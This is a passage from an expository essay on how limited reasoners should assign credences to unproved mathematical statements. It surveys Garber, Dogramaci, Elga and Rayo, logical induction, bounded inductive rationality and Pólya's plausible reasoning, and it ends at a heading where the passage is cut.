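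When they learn the entailment, both condition on it, dividing by their prior credence in it, 0.40. Ruth's credence in A rises from 0.60 to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and her credence in B to 0.875. Carl's credence in A falls to 0.375, while his credence in B stays at 0.50. Garber's standard, unlike Hacking's, specifies exactly how each of them should update.

Garber's version also covers learning that A implies B when the person already has a proof of B. Crossing out possibilities alone cannot handle this case, because "A and not-B" already has credence 0 and ruling it out changes nothing. In Garber's example, a person has credence 0.4 in a hypothesis, 1 in the evidence, 0.4 that the hypothesis entails the evidence, and 0.3 that the hypothesis is true and entails the evidence. Learning of the entailment raises the credence in the hypothesis from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A mathematician can likewise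 become more confident of a conjecture by finding that it implies a known theorem.

But if the 0.3 had been 0.1, the credence would have dropped to 0.25, and Garber's conditions allow that too. They don't determine whether Ruth or Carl had the better starting credences. By these conditions, someone who has thought hard about how the two claims are connected gets no more credit than someone who picked numbers at random.

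In another respect the standard is too strict, because a person must still be certain of every tautology that can be built from the chosen sentences. Eells objected that some of these will be extremely complex. Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, which would be true even if their language were unrestricted. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that approaches of this type have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the puzzle about old evidence.

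Garber defends the restriction by saying that scientists use probability like a hand-held calculator, entering only what they need for one problem. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, similarly describes a reasoner who first constructs a "small world" of relevant possibilities and then uses probabilities inside it, which keeps the calculations manageable. But Greco thinks open-minded and dogmatic people differ in how they construct the small world, and concedes that this stage is hard to formalise. If the same is true of mathematicians, much of what makes one reason better than another happens before the laws of probability apply.

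### Why obvious steps cannot be the standard

It is tempting to look for a rule between Hacking's and full coherence. One could require people to respect every obvious entailment and excuse them from the rest. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a short proof that this is impossible for anyone with a single set of credences. Take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. To respect an entailment is to be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise, so

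credence in A₁ ≤ credence in A₂ ≤ ... ≤ credence in Aₙ.

The person must therefore respect the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, however hard it is to see. Long multiplication consists of obvious steps, and each sentence in the chain can repeat the earlier lines and add one more. So anyone who respects every obvious step must be as sure that 2^67 − 1 is composite as they are of the rules of arithmetic, even if they have never seen its factors.

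One could soften the rule, in the spirit of measuring how incoherent someone is, by letting the credence fall by up to 0.01 at each step. The rule would then require nothing for a proof with a hundred steps. But it would still require a credence of at least 0.90 in the conclusion of a ten-step proof from certain premises, even if nobody had thought of the proof.

In *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, Gaifman (2004) assigns credences to a limited set of sentences and counts only deductions that stay within that set. A long proof therefore usually doesn't constrain the credences, because some of its intermediate lines are missing from the set. In the Goldbach example, if the set contains only A and B, the credence in B may be lower than the credence in A. If the set also contains the sentence that every odd number above 5 is 3 more than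 an even number above 2, along with the remaining lines of the argument, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. Gaifman accepts that credences on this approach change with the context.

A lazy mathematician can still satisfy this requirement by considering very few sentences. The problem does not determine in advance which sentences belong in the set, because a large part of solving a mathematical problem is finding intermediate statements that nobody had thought to consider.

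Skipper and Bjerring avoid the chain by describing which entailments people can come to respect by reasoning, instead of requiring people to respect them already. They represent a person's resources by n, the number of inference steps the person can take. If subtracting 3, splitting the even number into two primes and adding 3 back are one step each, a person needs n to be at least 3 to get from A to B. Respecting each short inference does not commit a person to the long one, since two three-step inferences may take six steps together.

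They prove that if the person has credence x in A, and B can be reached from A within n steps, then some course of reasoning of at most n steps will leave the person with a credence of at least x in B. Likewise, the person can become certain of any tautology provable within n steps.

The proof uses "impossible worlds", an idea Jaakko Hintikka developed in the 1970s. These are descriptions of how things might be that may contain contradictions or gaps. Reasoning adds conclusions to each description but doesn't change its probability. In the Goldbach example, the description "A and not-B", with probability 0.20, gains the conclusion B and keeps not-B. The credence in B becomes 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70, while the credence in not-B stays at 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. These add up to 1.20, so a bookmaker who knows nothing about primes can sell the person a ticket on each and be certain to profit. To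 avoid this, the model would need a further rule that discards descriptions once they contain an open contradiction.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago also object that the model describes what people *can* infer but not what they *should* infer. It always allows people to take no steps, so someone who could prove a result in three steps and does not bother breaks no rule. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a theory of what people can do at least limits what we may demand of them. They also doubt that a formal theory should require particular inferences. A person who drew every conclusion within reach would fill their mind with trivialities, just as someone who gathered all the available evidence would mostly collect junk.

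### What a person ought to have considered

Dogramaci thinks that people are sometimes required to draw a conclusion, and tries to say when. His proposal amends Hacking's in two ways. It replaces what a person knows with what the person is in a position to know, since otherwise people could escape every requirement by refusing to believe things. It also applies only to statements that the person has considered or ought to have considered. This restriction comes from Gilbert Harman, who observed that it would be pointless to infer "birds fly or the moon is cheese" from "birds fly", and then all the endless other consequences of one's beliefs.

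The amendments respond to David Christensen's argument that logical omniscience is the ideal. Christensen describes Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but is not confident that she is in danger. This is clearly irrational. Christensen argues that a person who made no mistakes of this sort would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci answers that Kelly is at fault because the conclusion is one simple step away and she ought to care about it, but neither is true of most theorems.

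Christensen also compares ideal reasoning to ideal chess, which we can all understand although no human plays it. Dogramaci objects that chess players have to move on their turn, whereas a thinker can have no opinion. This is a good answer for theorems that nobody cares about, but less good for a mathematician choosing which conjecture to spend five years on, who needs an opinion about whether it is true.

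Dogramaci adds rules for changing credences. When people consider two statements and are in a position to know that the first is true only if the second is, they must raise their credence in the second or lower their credence in the first until the first is no higher than the second. They must do so *because* of what they can know, so a lucky correction made for some other reason does not count. In the Goldbach example, this applies to anyone who has thought about both claims and can see the step of subtracting 3. It also applies to the mathematician with credence 0.9 that 91 is prime, provided the question matters to them, because one short division settles it.

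So laziness is no longer always an excuse. But the standard depends heavily on the phrase "in a position to know", which Dogramaci does not define. He assumes that people are in a position to know what follows by simple steps, but not remote consequences such as Fermat's Last Theorem when they lack a proof. Most of a mathematician's work lies between these extremes. Where nobody is in a position to know the answer, the rules barely constrain credences. Before anyone had evidence that 2^67 − 1 was composite, a person with credence 1/46 that it was prime and a person with credence 0.6 could both have followed all the rules.

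### Having information and finding it

To get around the chain of obvious steps, Elga and Rayo give one person several sets of credences, each fully coherent and each used on different occasions. They describe two people trying to complete an English word that has four blanks followed by MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other could use the word in an essay, or answer correctly if asked whether it ends in MT, so the information is available to this person for some tasks but not for filling in the blanks.

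The same applies to logic. A competent person must respect an obvious entailment while attending to the sentences involved, but need not do so at other times. Each step of a long proof can therefore be obvious to someone at some moment without that person ever respecting all the steps at once. Gottlob Frege understood his own system of logic, but did not see that one of its axioms led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell's letter drew his attention to the relevant instance.

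Elga and Rayo also describe how such a person reasons. The villain Moriarty offers Dr Watson a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if a certain complicated sentence about the weather is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

Watson first thinks the sentence may well be true, and any credence above 0.05 makes the ticket look worth buying. Then he examines its parts. The first is equivalent to S, the last is equivalent to W, and the middle one denies that both are true. As he considers each part, he conditions all his sets of credences on how "and", "or" and "not" work in it. By the end the sentence has credence 0, so he declines the bet.

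Elga and Rayo's best answer to the complaint about laziness is to treat stopping to think as a decision like any other and evaluate it by its expected benefit. If Watson expects that a minute's thought will probably save him £5, he acts irrationally by his own standards when he buys the ticket at once. By the same principle, Savage's bettor can be excused for not computing the remote digit of π. However, the expected benefit depends on Watson's present credences. If he is convinced that thinking never helps him, then according to the theory he should buy the ticket immediately, and the theory gives no grounds for calling his conviction unreasonable.

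The theory can also be too strict. Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo the example of a poker player waiting for a card from a shuffled deck and wondering whether it will be an ace or a heart. The chance is 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52, and their simple model requires the player to get this right immediately. Elga and Rayo agree that this is often too much to require. They expect that what is obvious to real people is too messy for a concise mathematical description.

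Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, a blog post from 2026, argues that many of these theories describe the failure without explaining it. A weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A theory with impossible worlds might say that the player gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. Schwarz asks what that situation could have been. The player knew that the opponent's bishop could go to the fatal square, and knew how every piece moves. Each step of an explanation of the checkmate would be something the player already knew, so the trouble was in retrieving and combining the information. Schwarz noticed the same thing when explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For a two-digit number the explanation is that

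10a + b = 9a + (a + b),

and 9a is always divisible by 3. At no point did she learn a new fact.

Schwarz finds divided credences more promising, but still too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but fail with seven or eight, and the models he knows of do not predict this. He thinks a good theory would have to describe how people store and find information, and he is not sure that a simple one exists.

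Defenders of impossible worlds can answer that their aim is to say which credences are reasonable, and that psychologists can explain how people form them. This is a fair reply for Hacking, who asks only what the person has ruled out. It is less useful to anyone who wants to blame the mathematician who thinks 91 is prime but excuse the buyer of a ticket on 2^67 − 1. Both know how to multiply, so in Schwarz's sense both have the information they need. A theory that treats them differently therefore has to measure how much work it takes to find the factors.

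## Immunity only to bets that can be found quickly

Computer scientists measure the work a problem takes by counting the steps a program needs to solve it. This suggests repairing the betting argument by keeping immunity to losing bets as the standard but counting only the bets that an opponent could find in a limited number of steps. Demski and Garrabrant mention this as one answer to their question. *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant wrote with four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works it out in full.

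The opponents in this theory are bounded bettors, who can use only betting strategies that a program can compute within a stated time limit. The theory also changes what counts as losing. A reasoner fails only if an opponent can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited amount, so one bad bet is not enough to fail.

### A market in mathematical statements

A hypothetical market opens every day, forever. Each day, a program called a theorem prover adds a finite number of results to a list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but those with only long proofs appear late.

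The reasoner is another program. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 on every sentence, and these prices are its credences. Anyone may buy or sell the usual tickets at these prices. Each ticket is worth 1.00 if its sentence is true.

A trader is a program that writes an order for each day. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a trader with a basic grasp of arithmetic and some doubts about the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture:

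| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.90 | buy 4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 0.05 | sell 3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 0.98 | sell 1 |

The order costs 4 × 0.90 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.98 = 2.47. The holdings are worth 3.00 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 4.00 if it is false, so the trader profits either way.

Traders must obey two restrictions. First, the number of steps a trader takes to write its order for day n may not exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. A trader that meets this limit is "efficiently computable". Its computing time can grow from day to day, but not exponentially. Second, an order must be a continuous function of the day's prices. For example, a trader cannot buy a whole ticket at every price below 0.50 and sell one at every other price. Its order has to pass from buying to selling without a jump, although the range of prices over which it does so may be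 very narrow.

### What it takes to exploit the market

Most tickets concern statements that nobody has settled, so a trader's holdings usually have no definite value. They are therefore valued separately in every plausible world. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in keeping with propositional logic, and it is plausible on day n if everything on the prover's list for that day is true in it. In the early days, 2^67 − 1 is prime in some plausible worlds, but those worlds stop being plausible as the list grows.

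Plausible worlds resemble the cases a person has not yet ruled out in Hacking's proposal. But Hacking's standard let people keep a case open by not thinking about it. Here the theorem prover rules cases out regardless of the reasoner's effort, so a lazy reasoner gains nothing by leaving them open.

A trader's net worth is the combined value of its cash and tickets, which depends on the day and on which of the worlds plausible that day is considered. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each, is bounded below but not above. This means its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains eventually exceed any fixed amount. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, relative to the market's theorem prover. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of credences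 that meets this criterion.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever, and the prover lists the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one ticket a day. Through day 9, it could lose at most 4.50. From day 10 on, every ticket is worth 1.00 in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is ahead by 0.50 × n and therefore exploits the market.

The lower bound distinguishes exploitation from reckless gambling. A trader that buys more and more tickets on an undecided conjecture gains without limit in the worlds where the conjecture is true, but also loses without limit in the worlds where it is false.

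Valuing tickets this way also works for bets that are never settled. When tickets paid only on proof, a person with credence 0.4 in A and 0.4 in not-A could sell both and hope that no proof came. Here the pair is worth 1.00 in every plausible world from the moment a trader buys it for 0.80, even if the axioms don't decide A. A trader that buys the pair every day gains 0.20 a day without risk, so a logical inductor cannot keep offering these prices indefinitely.

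### Why such credences exist

It isn't obvious that any program could satisfy the criterion, since it has to hold out against infinitely many traders at once. *Logical Induction* proves that one can, for any theorem prover, by the following construction:

1. List all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each day, run each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If it produces a valid order in that time, accept the order, and otherwise treat it as ordering nothing. Every efficiently computable trader is somewhere on this list.
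2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Scale down a copy's orders whenever they could push its losses past its budget in some plausible world.
3. Combine all the copies into one big trader, the "trading firm". The copy of trader number k with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b), and it joins on day k.
4. On day n, search for prices at which the firm's order for that day can gain at most 2^−n in any world.

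If any trader exploits the market, so does the firm. One copy of that trader has a budget large enough that its trades are never scaled down, and the firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. The other copies together can lose at most the sum of b × 2^−(k+b), which is 2. But the fourth step keeps the firm's total gains below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no trader does.

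A small case shows how the prices come about. Suppose that only one sentence is for sale, at price p, and that the firm consists of two traders. The first orders 0.9 − p tickets and has weight 1/2. The second orders 0.3 − p tickets and has weight 1/4, and a negative order is a sale. The firm's order is

(0.9 − p)/2 + (0.3 − p)/4,

which is zero at p = 0.7. At this price the first trader's share of the order is to buy a tenth of a ticket and the second's is to sell a tenth, so the firm does nothing. The credence of 0.7 is a compromise between the two traders, closer to the one with more weight.

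With many sentences, each order may depend on all the prices, so the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The map here takes each price and adds the number of tickets the firm would buy at the current prices, counting sales as negative and stopping at 0 or 1. It is continuous on the cube of possible prices, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only tickets that cost 1 and sells only tickets that cost 0, which brings no profit in any world. A program can find prices close enough to these by trying one list of fractions after another.

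The proof needs continuous orders because some sentences are about the market itself. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. A trader allowed to switch abruptly between buying and selling would buy at any price below 0.50 and sell at 0.50 or above, so no price would balance its orders.

### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

Suppose a program takes a very long time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general. Let statement n be the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each statement is quick to write down, and the theorem prover can prove it by running the program to the end. But the proofs get slower, taking perhaps 10 days for the first statement, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third.

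A logical inductor's credence in statement n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, no matter how long after day n the prover proves that statement. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently.

To see why, suppose the price of statement n on day n were below 0.95 for infinitely many n. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one ticket, hold it until the prover listed the statement, and then repeat the process. It would gain at least 0.05 each time and never have more than 0.95 at stake, so its gains would grow without limit. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price can be below 0.95 on only finitely many of these days. The same argument works for 0.99 or 0.999.

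The real trader in the proof is slightly more complicated. It has to buy fractions of a ticket as the price drops, to keep its orders continuous. It also doesn't have time to rerun the whole theorem prover each day to see whether its ticket has won, so it checks for only a limited number of steps. It may therefore detect a proof long after the prover has found it, but it loses no money from the delay.

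*Logical Induction* compares the situation to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas largely without rigorous proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust the next one, even if he could not prove it. The result requires a source whose statements are all theorems. Credences in statements from a source with even a small fixed share of errors would not approach 1.

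### The price of a remote digit

The second case concerns digits of π at places that get further apart extremely fast. *Logical Induction* picks these places using the Ackermann function, whose fourth value here already has more digits than anyone could write down. Let statement n be that the nth of these digits is a 7. About a tenth of these statements should be true, but there seems to be no quick way to tell which.

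Suppose a reasoner's price for statement n on day n is 0.08 or less on infinitely many days. A trader can buy tickets on those days, never holding more than one unsettled ticket. If a tenth of its tickets pay, 1,000 tickets cost at most 80.00 and bring in about 100.00. If the price is instead 0.12 or more on infinitely many days, the trader sells, taking in at least 120.00 on 1,000 tickets and paying out about 100.00. Either way, it eventually exploits the market. So a logical inductor's price must approach 0.10, and the same argument applies to each of the other nine digits.

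This argument assumes that a tenth of the tickets the trader buys pay out. That assumption might fail, because the price might be low on exactly the days when the digit is not a 7, and then the trader would lose. The theorem therefore assumes that the digits are pseudorandom, in the sense that if any efficient rule picks out infinitely many of the statements, one tenth of those it picks are true, even if the rule uses the prices.

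The prices will approach 0.10 if this assumption is true, even if nobody ever proves it. When Yuan discussed the example in 2016, it was an open problem whether π is normal in base 10. Normality would imply that each digit makes up a tenth of the whole expansion, but even a proof of it would not establish the assumption, because normality does not determine how often each digit appears at such widely spaced places.

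The same kind of strategy separates the two credences about 2^67 − 1 that the plain Dutch book did not. Suppose someone prices "N is prime" at 0.60 for many numbers of about this size. A trader who knows nothing about factoring can sell this person tickets on 46 of them for 27.60 and expect to pay out about 1.00. The same trader can expect to break even against someone whose price is 1/46. A trader using the fast primality tests that mathematicians now have would beat them both, and a logical inductor would eventually have to price large numbers as accurately as those tests allow. How good a credence is therefore depends on what the opponents can compute. This seems right for 1/46, which was sensible when testing such a number took years but would be careless today.

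### Other consequences

The credences of a logical inductor also settle down. If the price of a statement kept swinging, a trader could buy a ticket at 0.40 and sell it at 0.60, gaining 0.20 each time. The credences settle down in whatever order the theorem prover lists its results, so the person who could drive a credence up and down forever by choosing which theorems to prove next can do so here only for a limited time. The limiting prices are coherent, although no program can ever reach full coherence.

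Prices become coherent in some ways earlier. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of "the output on input n is 0", "... is 1" and "... is 2" add up to nearly 1 by day n, once n is large. This holds even if the program is far too slow to run, because a trader can buy or sell all three tickets together without knowing which will pay.

If the axioms leave a statement undecided, its price stays away from 0 and 1 in the limit. A trader with 1.00 to spend can enforce this by buying a ticket for at most 0.50, another for at most 0.25, another for at most 0.125, and so on. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would buy infinitely many tickets, each worth 1.00 in worlds that the prover never rules out.

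If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, a logical inductor will therefore never approach certainty about it, however many even numbers it sees checked. Sawin and Demski's theorem about learning from instances makes some such sacrifice unavoidable. But the inductor does come to expect that a search for a counterexample will fail if it runs for any length of time a program can specify. It would act almost like someone who believed the conjecture, while keeping some credence that a counterexample exists beyond the reach of those searches.

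Logical inductors also have accurate credences about their own current credences, and they expect their later credences to be better. If each day n has its own sentence, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.80", their prices for these sentences approach 0.80, so closely that no trader can predict which side of it they will fall on. Logical inductors are also well calibrated, with qualifications that matter when judging credences by their accuracy.

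*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties people have wanted from reasoning about unproved mathematics. It builds only two into the theory, computability and approximate immunity to Dutch books, and ten others follow. The paper takes this as evidence that the criterion captures a part of good reasoning, much as the laws of probability gained support when they all turned out to follow from immunity to Dutch books. This is fairly good evidence that the criterion is not arbitrary, but nearly all of these properties hold only in the long run.

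### How little the criterion requires today

*Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every one of its credences is set to 0 on day 23. The same is true if its credences on the first million days are changed, however badly. Traders can win only a finite amount from a finite number of bad days, and the criterion allows finite losses.

People have held credences about mathematics for only a finite number of days, so none of those credences can violate the criterion. This includes a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A, which is a mistake even by the plain Dutch book standard, and correctly so. Only a way of forming credences that would keep making the mistake forever can violate the criterion.

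No program can calculate deadlines by which the credences must become good, because the deadlines could be used to decide whether any statement of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for each statement and each margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the statement were a theorem. One could then run the theorem prover while checking the price against the deadlines for margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the statement is a theorem, the prover will list it. If not, its price has a limit below 1 and will eventually be outside one of the margins after that margin's deadline.

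The construction is also far too slow to be practical, because it runs an ever longer list of programs and finds its prices by trial and error. Any logical inductor must be slower than the traders it has to resist. If a trader could compute the market's prices within its own time limit, it could exploit sentences that are true exactly when their own price is below 0.50. For each one, the trader would calculate the price, know whether the sentence was true, and buy or sell a fixed number of tickets accordingly, gaining at least 0.50 a ticket every time.

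This makes it harder to excuse a reasoner's ignorance by limiting the opponent. The theory describes a mathematician who is safe from opponents with far less computing time, not one who is safe from equally able colleagues. The construction still works with a lower time limit for opponents, but the reasoner can then miss patterns that the excluded opponents would have found. The theory doesn't determine the right limit for a human being.

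According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory also sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do, and gives no effective estimate of how much computation a particular task requires. A logical inductor also can't be directed to focus on a particular question. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture looks for statements that might imply or refute it, but the construction cannot do this and instead works through all its traders and all their sentences.

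### Whether mathematicians reason like this

The philosopher David Corfield raised this last point in a comment under Yuan's article. He thought that what gives mathematicians reasoned degrees of belief in conjectures was one of the most interesting aspects of the subject, and he expected the theory to offer very little about it. He was thinking especially of analogies, which often guide mathematicians before any theory exists to explain them.

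Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that a logical inductor does detect a certain kind of analogy. Suppose a program can efficiently list two series of hard statements about two different kinds of object, and corresponding statements are usually both true or both false. The inductor's credences in corresponding statements will then move closer together, except where it finds a better way to predict when they differ. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting in principle, but doubted that many real analogies consist of two lists that match item by item.

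Benson-Tilsen then gave a more general argument. Suppose mathematicians have a mental procedure for making creative leaps that tend to be right. Presumably an efficient program could carry out the same procedure and bet on the results. That program would be one of the traders, so the inductor's credences would eventually have to be at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions.

If the premise is right, this is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't explain how mathematicians reason. The inductor would match them because something equivalent to a mathematician was already among its traders, and the argument doesn't describe what that trader does. Yuan thought that how people actually use analogies is probably a question for cognitive science, while the theory describes how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. The two accounts can be compared once both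 are available.

The comparison has some promise, because the traders need not have opinions about mathematics as a whole. One trader might only compare the prices of A and "not not-A", buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. Useful credences emerge from many narrow rules like this, because traders whose rules keep losing use up their budgets, while successful traders go on influencing the prices. A mathematician's judgement may well be a similar mixture of rules of thumb, each trusted according to its record. If so, the theory would explain how someone can judge a conjecture sensibly without being able to give a single clear reason.

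The construction and mathematicians work with very different material, though. The construction treats sentences as little more than numbered labels, and might receive from the prover only the information that sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true and that sentence 8517 is false. Mathematicians start with definitions, pictures and some idea of why a result holds. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that how their algorithm updates its credences is not very transparent, and leave room for a more principled account of how a single inference should change a credence. A mathematician deciding how much more confident to be after seeing a new partial result needs such an account.

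### From credences to choices

Credences matter partly because people act on them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the same approach directly to choices. It begins with a choice between a sure payment of 0.60 and a ticket that pays the value, 0 or 1, of the binary digit of π at place 10^100. As in Savage's case, the standard theory recommends only calculating the digit. Taking the 0.60 seems clearly right for anyone who can't do that, and the paper aims for a theory that explains why.

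Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. In place of traders there are "hypotheses", programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. As the rejections continue, the rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

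Together, the two conditions force the agent to find good options, but neither would achieve much alone. An agent could meet the first by always estimating 0, and the second by always estimating 1, since no hypothesis can promise more than 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues show this with bets on π. In round t, the agent chooses between a sure payment, which varies by round, and a ticket on the binary digit at place 2^t. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and from some point on the agent's estimates are at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the tickets pay 0.50 on average, which is more than this hypothesis promises, so the agent cannot keep rejecting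 it either. The same is true for a promise of 0.499.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of 0.50 and the sure payment. Since the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the ticket when the sure payment is below 0.50 and take the payment when it is above 0.50, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

A program can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward the agent gets. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. The program also pays every hypothesis a small allowance, for instance 1/(n × i²) to hypothesis number i in round n, so that those that have run out can bid again. Each hypothesis's allowance adds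 up without limit over time, but the total allowance paid per round shrinks toward zero, so the resulting overestimates disappear on average. Like a logical inductor, an agent that meets the standard has to be slower than the hypotheses it considers.

In this theory, immunity to losing bets follows from good reasoning rather than defining it. If in every round the agent could efficiently find an option that guarantees a certain reward, it earns at least that much on average in the long run. When refusing to bet is such an option, nobody can keep taking the agent's money for ever.

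The theory also covers choices in which no agent can both know the value of each option and always choose the better one. Suppose one option pays 0.50, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would know that the second was worth more, and would choose the second, contradicting what it knew. The agent in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory learns that it gets 0.50 from the first option and nothing whenever it tries the second, and settles on the first.

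This example helps explain why they did not take a logical inductor's credences and calculate expected rewards from them. That calculation requires credences about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and a logical inductor provides no reliable ones. Their theory uses only the rewards an agent actually receives, but it provides no credences in mathematical statements. They leave open whether one could strengthen it to give the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

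Their guarantees, too, hold only in the long run. The agent may begin with any odds on the binary digits of π, and has to learn to treat remote digits as even bets. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss the hope for a theory that would tell people in practice what odds to offer their colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture, and write that "such a theory cannot exist". A mathematician deciding whether to spend five years on a conjecture has to get the odds from the evidence about that conjecture, and neither theory explains how to weigh it.

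## How mathematicians weigh evidence short of proof

The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya tried to describe this weighing from his own experience of research. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*, Pólya (1954) argues that even mathematics, the strictest deductive discipline, depends heavily on guessing, induction and analogy. Plausible inference is reasoning from evidence short of proof to a higher or lower credence in a statement, and Pólya thought it followed a few recurring patterns. Three of them matter most here:

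- A implies B, and B turns out to be true. A becomes more credible.
- A implies B, B was very improbable in itself, and B turns out to be true. A becomes very much more credible.
- A is analogous to B, and B turns out to be true. A becomes somewhat more credible.

The first pattern would be a textbook fallacy if offered as a proof, since B can be true while A is false, but it is a legitimate reason to change one's credence in A.

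### Verified consequences

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, derives the first two patterns from Bayes's theorem, the formula behind conditioning. Write P(A) for the credence in A beforehand, and P(B | not-A) for the credence that B would be true if A were false. Because A implies B, there are two ways for B to be true. Either A is true, or A is false and B is true anyway. Learning B leaves only these two possibilities, so the new credence in A is the first one's share of the total:

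P(A | B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B | not-A) × P(not-A)).

Suppose the credence in A starts at 0.30. Everything then depends on how likely B would have been without A.

| P(B \| not-A) | Calculation | New credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.035) | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.63) | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70) | 0.30 |

The last row is an exception to the first pattern. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* gives the example of trains that run every 15 minutes on Mondays. If they run every 15 minutes all week, seeing them do so is no evidence that today is Monday.

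People can disagree about which row they are in. Goldbach's conjecture implies that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes. Gowers imagines a beginner who thinks large primes are so rare that two of them would add up to 10,000,000 only by luck. The beginner might become much more confident of the conjecture on learning that two primes do add up to it. A number theorist knows that there are plenty of primes below 10,000,000 and that some pair was almost bound to work, so the same news is almost no evidence for the conjecture.

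### True analogues

Pólya justified the third pattern more tentatively. If two statements A and B are analogous, one can hope that a more general statement H implies both. Confirming B then raises credence in H, which raises credence in A. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had analysed analogy this way in the 1930s, according to *From numerical proportions to analogical proportions between probabilities* (2026).

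How strongly an analogy supports a conjecture depends on how confident one is that something lies behind the analogy. Suppose two analogous conjectures, A and B, would both follow from a hypothesis H, which has credence 0.20. If H is false, A and B each have probability 0.40, independently of each other. The credence in A is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52. Learning that B is true raises the credence in H to 0.20/0.52, or about 0.38, and the credence in A to about 0.63. If the credence in H had been 0.02, the credence in A would have risen only from 0.41 to 0.43.

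Pólya's main example is Leonhard Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which Corfield, in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, retells. A polynomial that equals 1 at zero is a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The function (sin x)/x is not a polynomial, but it behaves like one in several respects, and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler guessed that it factorises in the same way:

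(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) ...

The coefficient of x² is −1/6 on the left, from the standard series for the sine, and −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/π² on the right, so the sum in brackets should be π²/6. Euler checked this to several decimal places but was still not completely sure of it. The analogy has limits, since the factorisation fails for (tan x)/x, which becomes infinite at some points, and for the exponential function, which has no roots. The H of the example is the general theorem, found later, that covers both polynomials and (sin x)/x.

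### The evidence once held for the Riemann hypothesis

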